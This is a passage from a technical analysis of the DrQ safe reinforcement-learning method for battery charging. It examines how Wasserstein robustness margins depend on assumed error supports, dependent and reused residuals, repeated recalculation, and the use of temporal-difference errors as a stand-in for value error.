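must be finite for some exponent a greater than 1. The exponential grows so fast that A is finite only if the probability of an error falls very quickly with its size. Distributions that meet this condition have *light tails*.

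The resulting radius contains two constants that depend on a, on the value of A and on the dimension. Chen and Paschalidis note that these constants are unknown in practice and that the radius may be too conservative to use. The data are a poor guide to A because the rarest errors contribute most of it. Consider again errors that are 0.3 V in 3% of steps and otherwise zero. If the designer measures them in units of 0.1 V and chooses a = 2, the true value is

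A = 0.97 + 0.03 · e⁹ ≈ 244.

A sample of twenty residuals contains no large error 54% of the time, and the estimate is then 1. The designer therefore has to know in advance how quickly large errors become rare, which is as hard to know as D.

Knowing the true mean μ and standard deviation s would be enough to set a margin, even without a radius. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, an error exceeds μ + 7s with a probability of at most 1/(1 + 7²), which is 2%. In the example, μ is 0.009 V and s is 0.051 V, so the margin would be 0.37 V, enough to cover the errors of 0.3 V. But in 54% of samples of 20 residuals, the estimated mean and standard deviation are both zero, so a margin calculated from them is also zero.

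Light-tail conditions are more convincing for errors whose source is well understood. Boskos and colleagues assume bounded ranges for the initial state and the disturbances, and a light-tail condition for sensor noise. The designer knows how large this noise typically is and how quickly large values become rare. Their radius has to be larger because they estimate the states from noisy measurements instead of observing them directly. Part of this increase remains even with unlimited data. If that part were 0.001 V, it would add 0.05 V to the margin at η = 0.02. With 0.02 ohm of total resistance, that would lower the current the battery can sustain by 2.5 A.

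### Smaller radii

A tighter bound on the expected distance can also reduce the radius. Gracia and colleagues set the radius to the sum of a bound on this distance and a McDiarmid term, as in the one-dimensional argument above. Their bound uses the average size of the recorded errors as well as the width of the support, so it can be smaller than one based only on the width. They show that the resulting radius is smaller than those in several earlier papers.

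The formula still depends on the support, however, because the McDiarmid term is proportional to D and the estimate of the average error size includes a correction that depends on D. For a single error at DrQ's settings, using the sum of the two terms derived earlier would lower the required number of residuals from 19,560 to about 9,010. Even if the expected distance were zero, the McDiarmid term alone would keep the margin at D for the first 4,890 residuals, and the main battery study produces only about 3,500.

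Other published formulas can give a larger radius than DrQ's. Chen and Paschalidis quote one by Ji and Lejeune (2018), also for errors with finitely many values, that adds 3/4 to the width of the support whatever the unit, so the radius depends on the unit chosen. For D = 0.2 V, β = 0.98 and 19,560 residuals, DrQ's formula gives a radius of 4 millivolts. Ji and Lejeune's gives 27 millivolts if the designer works in volts and 5.7 millivolts if in millivolts.

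With enough data, the choice of formula matters less. Gracia and colleagues use 100 million samples in their robot simulations. With that many residuals, all of them zero, even DrQ's formula would give a margin of only 1.4% of D. A simulator can produce that many, but a real battery that yields one residual every 2.5 seconds would have to charge for almost eight years to do so. Margins based on the ranking of held-out residuals need far less data and don't require a known support, but they rest on other assumptions.

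### Estimating the constant from the same data

In their work on predictive control, Kandel and Moura keep the radius formula but replace D with a constant C that they compute from the residuals:

C = 2 · min over α > 0 of √( (1/(2α)) · [ 1 + ln( (1/N) Σ exp(α·dₖ²) ) ] ),

where dₖ is the deviation of the k-th residual from the mean. The designer no longer has to supply a width. If the average inside the logarithm were taken over the true distribution, C would express a light-tail condition. Kandel and Moura take it over the recorded residuals instead.

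The formula implies a simple limit on C. If M is the largest recorded deviation, no term of the sum exceeds exp(αM²), so the expression under the root is at most 1/(2α) + M²/2. For large α this approaches M²/2, and therefore

C ≤ √2 · M.

The constant can never be much larger than the largest deviation the controller has already seen.

Suppose again that the error is 0.3 V in 3% of steps, and that the errors in the other steps average zero and are at most 0.001 V in magnitude. For the true distribution, C is about 0.28 V. If a sample of 20 residuals contains none of the large errors, the C computed from it is at most 0.0014 V. At β = 0.98 and η = 0.02, the radius is then at most 0.0009 V and the margin at most about 0.045 V.

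The predictive controller starts with a randomly initialised model and has to stay safe in its first and only episode. After 20 one-second steps, it has at most 20 one-step residuals from which to estimate C. A sample of 20 residuals includes no large error 54% of the time, and errors then exceed the resulting margin in 3% of steps, although the certificate allows only 2%. The certificate also allows at most 2% of samples to lead to an inadequate margin, but here at least 54% do. The problem is most serious early in training, when residuals are few and protection matters most.

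## Independent samples and repeated use of the data

The radius formula assumes that the N residuals are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The residuals of a charging battery come from consecutive steps, and DrQ reuses the same steps after every episode. They therefore contain less information than N independent draws would, so the radius can be too small even if the designer knows the support exactly.

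### Why the residuals are not independent

Each step of a charging run begins where the previous one ended. In the circuit model of Kandel and Moura, the capacitor voltage at each step is 90% of its previous value plus a contribution from the current. The maximum current of 46 A raises the state of charge by only 1.4 percentage points per step. H is a smooth function of the state and the current, so if it understates the danger at one step, it will probably do so at the next, unless the current changes sharply.

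The residuals do not come from one fixed distribution either. The agent refits its networks between episodes, so each episode follows a different policy and may visit different states.

The agent also reuses its data, since it refits H to every stored step after each episode. By the end of the main battery study it has about 3,500 stored steps, and it has fitted H to those of the first episode 25 times. This does not inflate N as long as each step appears on the list once. But suppose that an implementation added the new residuals to the old list instead of replacing it. The list would then have

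140 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 45,500

entries for the same 3,500 steps. The formula would give a radius 3.6 times smaller. If all the residuals were zero, the margin would fall from D to 66% of D, although the agent had learned nothing more about its errors.

### Residuals from fitted data

Training adjusts H until its TD errors on the stored steps are small. The agent then uses these same errors to estimate how wrong H may be on steps it has not seen, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

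A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that someone predicts a quantity by the average of N observations, each with independent noise of variance σ². The average lies closer to those observations than the true mean does, so the mean squared error on them is σ²(1 − 1/N) in expectation. On a new observation it is σ²(1 + 1/N), because the average is itself slightly wrong. For a linear model with p parameters, fitted by least squares, the two figures are

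σ²(1 − p/N) on the fitted data, and σ²(1 + p/N) on new data with the same inputs.

The network for H in the main battery study has three inputs (the state of charge, the capacitor voltage and the current), hidden layers of 2, 5, 5 and 2 neurons, and 68 adjustable parameters. After the first episode, the agent fits these parameters to 140 stored steps. If the network behaved like a linear model with 68 parameters, its typical error on new steps would be 1.7 times that on the stored ones. After 25 episodes, the ratio would be only 1.02.

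If the designer sets the largest possible error as a number of standard deviations, the margin grows and shrinks with the spread of the residuals. It would then be about 40% too small in the second episode, the first in which the agent uses a margin. These figures are only an illustration, because a neural network is not linear and fits the data less closely if training stops early. The simulated battery also has no measurement noise, although a network can still match the recorded steps better than other steps.

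In the extreme case, a network with enough parameters reproduces every stored step. All residuals are then close to zero, and so is the margin, however large the errors are elsewhere. The designer can avoid this by computing residuals on steps withheld from the fit, but Kandel and Moura do not withhold any. The agent could also compute the TD error of each new step before fitting H to it. Fitting would not have shrunk those residuals, but they would measure the errors of the previous version of H.

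### A thousand residuals worth twenty-six

An example with a fixed error distribution and no fitting isolates the effect of dependence. At each step, the error repeats its last value with probability 0.95 and otherwise takes a fresh value, 0 or D with equal probability.

Let Z be the share of N recorded errors that equal D. To turn the empirical distribution into the true one, a share |Z − 1/2| of the probability has to move by a distance D, so

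W = D · |Z − 1/2|.

In *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013 preprint, published 2015), Fournier and Guillin use this two-point distribution to show that the expected distance can't shrink faster than 1/√N in general, even for independent samples.

Two errors that are k steps apart are equal if no fresh draw has occurred between them, and independent otherwise. Their correlation is therefore 0.95ᵏ. For a long record, this multiplies the variance of Z by

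1 + 2 · (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 39.

For 1,000 samples the exact factor is 38.2, because the record is finite. Dividing 1,000 by 38.2 gives an *effective sample size* of about 26, so the share Z is only as accurate as it would be with 26 independent errors. The process makes about 51 fresh draws in 1,000 steps, but some values last for one step and others for fifty, and this uneven weighting roughly halves the effective number of draws.

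With N = 1,000 and β = 0.98, DrQ's formula gives a radius of 0.088 D. The standard deviation of Z is 0.098, so the ambiguity set contains the true distribution only if Z is within about 0.9 standard deviations of one half. This happens about 63% of the time, rather than the 98% specified by β.

If the errors were independent, the same radius would miss the true distribution less than once in a million records. The formula therefore gives a much larger radius than independent errors from this distribution require, and the excess is enough to cover weaker dependence as well. If the error repeated with probability 0.7 instead of 0.95, coverage would still be about 98%. A designer who knew that the effective sample size was 26 could put that number into the formula and get a radius of 0.55 D, which always suffices here because Z cannot differ from one half by more than one half.

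### When dependence makes the margin too small

In this example the margin is adequate even when coverage fails, because half of all errors equal D and the agent will therefore set its margin to D. Dependence becomes dangerous when large errors are rare and the record is long enough for the margin to fall below D.

With the second battery study's settings, β = 0.9 and η = 0.05, the calculation with a known support gives a margin of 46% of D after 8,750 residuals that are all zero. But the error could equal D in 10% of steps and be zero otherwise, while repeating its last value with probability 0.999. On a real battery, such an error might come from room temperature or a drifting sensor, which carry over from one charging run to the next.

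If the 8,750 residuals were independent, the record would almost certainly contain hundreds of large errors. Here, the chance that it contains none is

0.9 × (1 − 0.001 × 0.1)⁸⁷⁴⁹ ≈ 38%.

The agent then uses a margin of 0.46 D, and errors exceed it in 10% of steps, twice the permitted share. Under the certificate, at most 10% of records should lead to an inadequate margin, but here at least 38% do. A designer with a record of 8,750 zeros could not tell from it that the margin was inadequate.

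When there are so few residuals that the margin still equals D, dependence cannot make it too small, because the agent is relying on the assumed support rather than the data. In the main study, this would apply throughout training, at least if the designer calculates in volts.

### Results for mixing sequences and Markov chains

Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds to two kinds of dependent data. The first is a stationary sequence, meaning one whose statistical properties do not change over time. The influence of each sample must also fade: the correlation between any function of one sample and any function of another k steps later is at most ρₖ, and the ρₖ have a finite sum. The second is a Markov chain that approaches a unique long-run distribution quickly enough and does not start too far from it.

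For a single bounded error, the expected Wasserstein distance then shrinks like 1/√N, as it does for independent samples. Only the constant changes, and Fournier and Guillin do not give its value. For dependent data they bound only the expected distance, so their result does not provide a confidence β. For independent samples they also bound the probability of a large distance, but they write that the dependent case "should be much more complicated".

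A designer who knows the ρₖ can fill both gaps for a single error with a cruder version of the earlier argument about the area between the true and the empirical distribution curves. With F = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), the gap between the curves has a standard deviation of at most √F/(2√N) at any point. The root-mean-square distance is then at most

D · √F / (2√N),

and by Chebyshev's inequality the actual distance exceeds √50 times this value with a probability of at most 2%. For the process that repeats with probability 0.95, F is 39. At η = 0.02, the margin can then fall below D only after about 1.2 million residuals. The same argument requires 31,250 if the residuals are independent.

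But the agent cannot learn the ρₖ reliably from its own record. The ρₖ must hold for every function of the samples, including one that indicates whether a rare error has occurred. In the example with a repeat probability of 0.999, 38% of records show no variation, so they contain no information about how long a large error lasts. DrQ's data are also not stationary while the policy keeps changing.

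Another approach is to thin out the data. *$L^2$ over Wasserstein* (2026) uses a 1979 lemma by Berbee to replace correlated samples with independent ones, at a cost that depends on how fast the dependence fades. The 0.95 process shows how this works. Two of its errors are independent as soon as a fresh draw has occurred between them. Suppose that the designer keeps every 125th of 1,000 residuals. Eight remain, with seven gaps between them, and the probability that any gap contains no fresh draw is at most

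7 × 0.95¹²⁵ ≈ 1.1%.

The theorem for independent samples applies to these eight residuals if the designer adds 1.1% to the probability of failure. However, the resulting radius is 0.99 D, which is useless. The designer must also know the repeat probability to choose the spacing.

### An ambiguity set made of Markov chains

Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data*, build the dependence between samples into the ambiguity set. Their data come from a single run of a Markov chain with finitely many states, and they count how often each transition occurs. The set contains every chain whose transition probabilities are close to the observed frequencies in relative entropy (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), with more weight on states that the run visited often.

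Such a set becomes wider when the data are persistent. In the 0.95 process, the error switches between 0 and D in 2.5% of steps. If a record of 1,000 steps shows exactly this frequency, and the radius is ln(50)/1,000, the worst chain in the set spends about 76% of its time at D. With independent errors, which switch in half of all steps, it would spend 54% of its time there. For the 0.95 process, the set therefore allows the share of large errors to be wrong by 26 percentage points. About 23 points would be enough for 98% coverage, and DrQ's formula allows only 9.

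The theorem guarantees that, for a radius r, the probability that the true cost exceeds the predicted worst case falls at least as fast as e^(−rT) as the number of samples T grows, apart from a factor that matters less and less. The radius in the example makes e^(−rT) equal to 2%, but the theorem gives no sample size at which 2% becomes accurate. Li and colleagues' method produced better decisions than methods designed for independent data in their tests, which included the purchases of 2,000 chocolate buyers.

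They also show why a learner would struggle to check the assumptions, by constructing pairs of Markov chains that are almost impossible to distinguish using a finite record. A more basic obstacle for reinforcement learning is that the theorem needs the data's transition probabilities to stay fixed. In their application, a retailer chooses which brands to offer, and the model assumes that this choice does not affect how customers switch between brands. But a charging agent's decisions determine which state the battery reaches next, so the transition probabilities change as the agent learns and changes its policy.

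### Independent runs, disturbances and simulators

Dependence within a run does not invalidate the guarantee if the designer treats each run as one sample. Li and colleagues note that an earlier Wasserstein guarantee for Markov decision processes, by Derman and Mannor, needs several independent runs. Boskos and colleagues also build a set for a system's state at a given time from independent runs of that system, using one estimate per run.

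A designer can largely achieve this kind of independence by returning the battery to 20% charge and repeating the run with the same policy. But each run then supplies only one residual per time step. At the settings of the main study, the margin could fall below D only after 19,560 runs. At 350 seconds each, these would take 79 days of uninterrupted charging, not counting discharge time. The policy would also have to stay fixed, but DrQ changes it after every run.

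Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, places the independence elsewhere. The next state is a function of the present state, the action and a random disturbance:

x′ = F(x, a, w).

Successive states depend on one another, but the disturbances w are i.i.d., and the designer has N independent samples of them. The ambiguity set surrounds the empirical distribution of these samples. With high probability, the worst-case cost calculated from this set is an upper bound on the resulting policy's true expected cost. Ramani proves this for any distance that satisfies a suitable concentration inequality, and lists the Wasserstein distance as an example.

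This assumption is easier to test than a mixing condition. If the designer knows F and can solve it for w, they can recover the disturbances from a recorded run and check them for correlations. This test can reveal strong dependence, but it can't prove independence. With DrQ, F is unknown, so the designer can't recover the disturbances.

Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, assume a simulator that can start from any state and action and return as many independent next states as the designer wants. The five results from 2025 and 2026 that they compare with their own rely on the same assumption. Whoever runs the simulator controls its random numbers, so the samples are independent by construction. It is still unclear whether the simulator matches the real battery.

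Their theorem also requires a large number of draws. For S states, A actions and a failure probability δ, the number for each pair of state and action must be at least

(16/p) · ln(2S²A/δ),

where p is the smallest positive transition probability. Suppose that the designer divides the battery's condition into 1,000 states and allows 47 different currents, with p = 0.1 and δ = 0.02. The simulator then has to produce about 3,560 draws per pair, or 167 million in total. A real battery cannot supply such data, because nobody can put it into an arbitrary state before each step.

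### Recomputing the margin

Even with independent samples, the confidence β applies to a single calculation. In the main study, DrQ calculates a margin for each of the 24 episodes after the first. If each ambiguity set misses the true distribution with a probability of up to 2%, the probability that at least one of them does so can be as high as

24 × 2% = 48%.

If the 24 failures were independent, the probability of at least one would be 38%. Each list of residuals includes the steps of the previous one, so failures will tend to coincide and the real probability may be lower, but the certificate guarantees only that it is at most 48%.

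The designer can restore the 98% by allowing each calculation a failure probability of 0.02/24. Because the radius depends on the square root of a logarithm, it increases only by a factor of

√( ln(1,200) / ln(50) ) ≈ 1.35.

In the second study, β is 0.9, so the uncorrected bound is 240% and guarantees nothing. The same correction enlarges the radius by 54%.

Kandel and Moura recompute the margin once per episode in an illustrative example, but at every step in their pseudocode, so the number of calculations is not entirely clear. Recomputing at every step would mean 3,360 calculations over 24 episodes of 140 steps, and the main study's radius would have to be 75% larger. If the designer does not know in advance how long training will last, the k-th calculation can have a failure probability of 0.02/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities never add up to more than 0.02, and the radius at the 24th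 calculation is 62% larger than without a correction. Boskos and colleagues similarly extend their own ambiguity sets to hold simultaneously over a finite period.

This correction requires only a small increase in the radius because it assumes that the formula is right for each separate calculation. It does little to correct for dependence between samples. In the process with a repeat probability of 0.95, a radius 35% larger covers the true distribution less than 80% of the time in a single calculation, although the corrected confidence is supposed to be 99.9%.

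### Violations per step and per episode

A valid margin limits the probability of a violation at each step, but the risk accumulates over an episode. If violations at different steps are independent, a 2% risk per step means an 87% chance of at least one violation in 100 steps, and a 94% chance in the 140 steps of the main study. Dependence can make this probability much smaller, because violations tend to cluster in the same episodes. In each of the following cases, the risk at every step is 2% and an episode contains two violations on average.

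| How violations are related | Share of 100-step episodes with at least one |
|---|---|
| All steps are independent | 87% |
| Each step repeats the previous outcome with probability 0.95, and is otherwise independent | 11% |
| All steps of an episode have the same outcome | 2% |

In the last case, every affected episode violates the limit from beginning to end. The three cases may be about equally harmful for a battery that ages a little with each violation, but the first is by far the worst for a battery that a single violation can destroy.

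A designer who knows nothing about the dependence can only add up the risks of the individual steps. To keep the total for a 100-step episode at 2%, the violation limit per step, η, has to be 0.0002. The number of residuals needed before the margin can fall below D is proportional to 1/η², so it rises from 19,560 to about 196 million. A battery that learns from its own charging runs therefore cannot collect enough residuals for a useful certificate covering whole episodes.

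In the main study, Kandel and Moura compare the 2% limit of their single-step constraint with the share of episodes that contained a violation (3 out of 240), which is a stricter test than the constraint requires. In the second study they count steps instead, and report violations in 4.82% of them against a limit of 5%. Depending on how these violations were distributed, anywhere from about 5% to 100% of episodes could have contained at least one.

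## Temporal-difference errors as a measure of model error

The certificate's third premise is that the residuals measure the relevant error. For DrQ, that error is the value error of H, but DrQ's residuals are temporal-difference (TD) errors.

Kandel and Moura consider the TD error a good indication of modelling error, but they acknowledge that it does not represent that error exactly, so "our theoretical guarantees do not exactly translate to real applications". To support using it, they cite Clement Gehring and Doina Precup, who found in 2013 that an agent can act more safely if it considers the size of its TD errors when choosing actions. Precup later co-wrote the paper by Fujimoto and colleagues, which gives the most detailed account of how TD errors can be misleading.

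### How errors cancel

A TD error compares two of the agent's own estimates, one for this step and one for the next. If both are wrong in the same direction, much of the error disappears from the comparison. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so only the errors remain when one subtracts it from the agent's version:

expected TD error = value error − γ · (expected value error at the next step).

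In the earlier example without discounting, the value error was 0.07 V but the TD error was only 0.03 V. After the step's cost of 0.01 V, the true total from the next state onward was 0.08 V, but the agent estimated it as 0.04 V. The TD error was the difference between the value errors at the two states, so the next state's error of 0.04 V was subtracted from the 0.07 V.

Fujimoto and colleagues use two artificial value functions to show how much value error and Bellman error can differ at a discount factor of 0.99. The first is wrong by 1 everywhere, with a random sign. The errors at the next step average out to zero, so the average size of the Bellman error is 1. The second is too high by 100 everywhere, so its Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100, which is also 1. They prove that an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with any average value error between about 0.5 and 100. The lower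 end occurs when the value errors alternate in sign from one step to the next, because they add up in the Bellman error instead of cancelling.

The battery studies use lower discount factors, 0.5 in the main study and 0.75 in the second, so less of the error cancels. If H is too low by 0.07 V everywhere, the TD error is 0.035 V at a discount factor of 0.5, 0.0175 V at 0.75, and zero without discounting.

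Strictly, the identity holds for a fixed policy, whereas DrQ's equation takes the lowest H in the next state. The identity still applies if the "true total" is the total from always taking the action with the lowest H.

The identity also concerns an average over possible next states, while a single TD error includes the randomness of the step. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the average squared TD error is the squared error in the Bellman equation plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. If H is perfect and the next state's value is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1 V, then at γ = 0.5 the TD errors are −0.025 V and 0.025 V, and DrQ would keep a margin although H has no error. This does not affect Kandel and Moura's results, because the simulated batteries are deterministic, but it would make the agent too cautious on a system with random disturbances.

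### Steps missing from the data

H can be wrong even when every TD error the agent computes is exactly zero, because the agent can only compute TD errors for steps it has recorded. Fujimoto and colleagues give a minimal example with two states in which every reward is zero, so every true value is also zero. The data contain a single step, from the first state to the second. If the network gives the first state a value of C and the second a value of C/γ, the recorded step satisfies the Bellman equation, but the value error in the first state is C, which can be any number. The TD error can also be nonzero when the recorded state's value is right. If the network gives the first state its correct value of zero and the second a value of −C/γ, the TD error is C.

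They prove that the same can happen whenever the policy would lead from a recorded state and action to a pair that is missing from the data. The battery agent's data lack almost all such pairs. If the agent can choose among 47 currents, each recorded step tests one current in one state and gives no direct information about the other 46. DrQ's equation takes the lowest H over all the currents in the next state, most of which the agent has never tried there. The minimum tends to select currents whose danger the network underestimates. If ten untried currents are equally dangerous, and each estimate of H is independently 0.01 V too high or too low with equal probability, the lowest of the ten estimates is too low in more than 99.9% of cases.

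*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reproduces the problem in a simulation. Like DrQ's equation, the simulation's equation assumes that the best next action is taken. The data covered 11 of the 4,795 possible state-action pairs, and reducing the equation error on those 11 did not bring the network's estimates for the other pairs close to their true values.

### Experiments with simulated robots

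Fujimoto and colleagues measured the size of these effects in *policy evaluation*, which means estimating the value of a fixed policy from recorded data. They used five standard tasks with simulated robots, including a running cheetah and a humanoid. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so each TD error was exactly the error in the Bellman equation. To find the true value of a recorded state and action, they started the simulator from that state and action and ran the policy for 1,000 steps.

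For each robot, they recorded a million steps of a fully trained policy and a million steps of each of five noisier versions. At the highest noise level, 0.5, the robot took a completely random action half the time. They then trained value networks in two ways. Bellman residual minimisation directly reduces the squared TD errors. Fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly fits the network to targets from a slowly updated copy of itself, and is closely related to the fitted Q-iteration that DrQ uses. The results below are for the humanoid, on test data gathered in the same way as the training data.

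| Training method | Training data | Mean squared TD error | Average value error, relative to the average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation | Policy's own steps | 1.11 | 6% |
| Residual minimisation | Noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Policy's own steps | 45.58 | 2% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Noise level 0.5 | 483.69 | 10% |

The network with the smallest TD errors had by far the least accurate values. Fitted Q-evaluation had larger TD errors but smaller value errors than residual minimisation on every noisy data set for all five robots. For this comparison, Fujimoto and colleagues removed some cheetah runs in which fitted Q-evaluation diverged.

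Missing data do not explain the whole gap between TD error and value error. Another experiment used one complete run of 1,000 steps to train the networks, so no relevant step was missing. For a one-legged hopping robot, residual minimisation reached an average TD error of 0.07 and an average value error of 5.54, which is 77 times as large. With fitted Q-evaluation, the ratio of value error to TD error ranged from 0.9 to 12 across the five robots.

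Some of their results are more favourable to TD errors. Among networks trained by residual minimisation and tested on the policy's own steps, those with smaller TD errors usually had smaller value errors, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.99. For fitted Q-evaluation, the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.81. Shrinking TD errors may therefore be some evidence that an agent's estimates are improving. But on data with a noise level of only 0.1, the correlations for residual minimisation were all negative, between −0.46 and −0.83. DrQ's stored steps are more like the noisy data, because they come from up to 25 episodes with different policies and some random exploration, while H describes what would happen if the agent always took the safest action.

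None of these experiments involved a constraint or a safety margin. They all used a discount factor of 0.99, which leaves far more room for errors to cancel than 0.5 or 0.75. The experiments show that small TD errors can accompany large value errors in ordinary training, but they don't show how often this happens in DrQ.

### How far discounting helps

The low discount factors are the best argument in DrQ's favour. Suppose that no TD error, at any state and action, is larger than B, and let E be the largest value error. By the identity, each value error is a TD error plus γ times the average value error at the next step, so

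E ≤ B + γE, and therefore E ≤ B/(1 − γ).

Fujimoto and colleagues prove this for a fixed policy. It also holds for DrQ's equation, because changing every H by at most E cannot change their minimum by more than E. The value error is therefore at most twice the largest TD error in the main battery study and at most four times the largest TD error in the second. At γ = 0.99, the bound would be 100 times the largest TD error. A designer could compensate by doubling the margin in the main study and quadrupling it in the second.

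However, this argument requires a bound on the TD errors at every state and action, including those the agent has never visited. An average over recorded steps is enough only if the data contain everything the policy does, in similar proportions. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proves a guarantee for choosing between value estimates, and the guarantee includes this condition explicitly. Its error bound is proportional to the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often that state-action pair appears in the data.

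The same factor applies to TD errors. If the policy spends 10% of its time on actions that make up only 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100. At γ = 0.5, an average TD error of 0.001 V then guarantees only that the average value error is at most

2 × 100 × 0.001 V = 0.2 V,

which is the whole width that Kandel and Moura assume for the error distribution. If the policy takes an action that the data don't contain at all, the ratio is infinite.

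Another gap remains even with complete data, because DrQ's chance constraint allows 2% of the errors to exceed the margin. A large TD error also affects the value errors of earlier steps. Suppose that 2% of steps, spaced well apart, have a TD error of 0.2 V and the rest have none. At γ = 0.5, the value error is 0.2 V at such a step and halves with each earlier step, to 0.1 V, 0.05 V and 0.025 V. A margin of 0.04 V covers 98% of the TD errors but only 94% of the value errors.

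Without discounting, the bound B/(1 − γ) no longer exists. TD errors of 0.001 V at each of 140 steps can add up to a value error of 0.14 V at the first step. The equation also doesn't determine the level of H. Subtracting 0.1 V from a correct H everywhere lowers both sides by the same amount, so every TD error stays at zero. The agent would then accept any action whose true total was 0.1 V or less. A run that ends in a state with a known value would rule this out, but H in the battery study has no input for the time remaining, so it can't account for the run being about to end.

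This matters because Kandel and Moura are inconsistent about discounting. They fit H to an equation with no discount factor, but their formula for the TD error has one. If they had implemented both as printed, a perfect H could produce nonzero TD errors. For example, with an estimate of 0.04 V for the next state and γ = 0.5, the TD error would be −0.02 V. Since their parameter tables give a discount factor for each study, the missing γ may just be a mistake in the notation.

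Discounting also makes distant violations hard to detect. At γ = 0.5, an unavoidable violation of 0.1 V ten steps ahead adds only 0.0001 V to H, far less than the likely error of a small neural network.

### Protection for the present step

A TD error can be informative about the present step even when it says little about the value error. The agent only takes actions for which H is zero or negative, provided that there are any. The TD error of such a step is

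TD error = c + γ · min H(s′,a′) − H(s,a).

The last term cannot reduce the TD error, because it subtracts a number that is zero or less. If the lowest H in the next state is zero or more, the TD error is at least c, the cost of the step. Whenever the TD error is at most q, the cost is then also at most q, and the voltage is at most 3.6 V.

For a constraint on one step at a time, it is enough that few TD errors exceed the margin. This explains how Kandel and Moura's margin could work without a bound on the value error, although they do not make this argument.

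The condition on the next state is easy to violate. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the actions the agent accepts will often have a negative H. If the lowest estimate in the next state is −0.2 V, γ is 0.5 and H is zero for the current action, a cost of 0.15 V gives a TD error of only 0.05 V. A designer can prevent this by replacing negative estimates with zero when computing the TD error. Negative estimates are always wrong, because costs are never negative and so neither is their total.

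The argument still doesn't show that the agent will avoid states from which a violation is inevitable. Showing that would require H to be accurate about later steps. This matters less for the equivalent-circuit battery in the main study, because if its voltage is within the limit now, a safe action is always available at the next step. The agent can set the current to zero, which removes the voltage across the internal resistance and lets the capacitor voltage fall. The resting voltage would have to rise by about 0.3 V for each percentage point of charge to cancel this effect, and it rises far more slowly. A car, by contrast, may be clear of an obstacle now but already moving too fast to stop.

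### A total subtracted from a voltage limit

DrQ calculates q from errors in H and then subtracts it from the voltage limit. Both q and the limit are in volts, but H adds up violations over many steps, while the limit applies to the voltage at one moment. A total of 0.2 V could mean one step 0.2 V above the working limit or ten steps 0.02 V above it.

If the residuals are value errors, the mismatch makes the agent too cautious rather than unsafe, because no single cost can be larger than the total. Suppose H is zero for some action, but the voltage will be 0.02 V above the working limit for ten steps whatever the agent does afterwards. Without discounting, the value error is 0.2 V. At 0.01 ohm, a margin that covers this error lowers the charging current by 20 A, although 2 A would be enough to keep the voltage within the limit. At γ = 0.5, the total is only about 0.04 V and the reduction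 4 A, so discounting removes most of the unnecessary reduction.

Without discounting, the result also depends on how often the agent acts. If it chose a current every 1.25 seconds instead of every 2.5, the same violation would last 20 steps and total 0.4 V. The margin could double even though the battery and its voltage were the same.

The mismatch also makes the width of the support harder to choose. A designer may know the largest plausible error in a voltage or a temperature, but the support in DrQ must cover the largest error in a discounted total. In their second study, Kandel and Moura use a support of 1 for every constraint, without a unit, although the limits apply to temperatures and chemical concentrations. If this means one degree for the temperature limit, errors can easily exceed it. For example, an unexpected excess of half a degree at each of ten steps gives a discounted total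 of 1.9 degrees at γ = 0.75.

### A margin that changes its own residuals

The finite-sample theorem allows the designer to choose q after looking at the residuals, but it assumes their distribution is fixed. In DrQ, the margin changes the costs, and the next TD errors depend on those costs. A new q therefore produces residuals with a different distribution, which the theorem's earlier calculation does not cover.

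The direction of this effect depends on the network. A large margin puts many recorded steps above the working limit and gives them substantial costs, so the values H has to fit vary widely. With a small margin, most costs are zero and H is nearly flat. The errors may therefore grow with the margin.

Suppose that the TD errors average zero, that their standard deviation is 0.002 V plus 5% of the current margin, and that the designer sets the new margin at ten standard deviations. Then

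new q = 0.02 V + 0.5 · old q.

Starting from 0.2 V, the margin falls to 0.12 V, 0.08 V and 0.06 V, and eventually settles at 0.04 V. Half of that 0.04 V exists only because the margin makes H harder to fit. If the standard deviation were 0.002 V plus 12% of the margin, each new margin would be 0.02 V plus 1.2 times the old one. The margin would grow to 0.26 V, 0.33 V and 0.42 V, and keep growing until it reached the designer's maximum or the agent could no longer charge the battery.

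Kandel and Moura discuss two reasons why q might not shrink. Noise in the measured voltage would leave TD errors that training cannot remove, so q would stay positive. If H failed to converge, q could oscillate or diverge, though they have not seen this in their experiments. They do not discuss q's effect on the costs as a separate cause.

After DrQ derives a new margin, the agent chooses its next actions with the existing H, which still contains the old margin. If the new margin is smaller, this does no harm, because the old margin is larger than the residuals require. If the new margin is larger, the calculation has shown that the margin in H is too small, but the agent keeps using it until the next fit. A designer could avoid this by refitting H before the next action whenever q increases, and repeating the calculation until the new margin is no larger than the one in H. Each repetition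 uses the theorem again, so the designer would have to divide the permitted probability of failure among all the uses.

Kandel and Moura also suggest, as future work, replacing the constant q with a second function that predicts the TD error for each state and action. The Wasserstein calculation would then cover only the errors of that prediction, so the agent would not need a wide margin in states where H is already accurate. The margin would still be based on TD errors rather than value errors.

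*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) studies robust training methods that add a penalty to the squared TD errors so that a small disturbance of the observed state does not change which action looks best. The paper proves that wrong values can score better than the true ones under such an objective. This result may seem to support the broader objection that changing a learner's objective for safety makes its values less accurate.

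The proof uses a problem with two states, three actions and a linear value function. Suppose the true values of the actions are 1, 0.10 and 0.09, and the disturbance has a size of 0.1. Changing the estimates to 1.1, 0.09 and 0.099 raises the squared TD errors by at most about 0.01 and lowers the penalty by 0.17. The best action stays the same, but its estimated value is too high and the other two actions are ranked in the wrong order. Korkmaz reports similar distortions in neural networks trained on Atari games.

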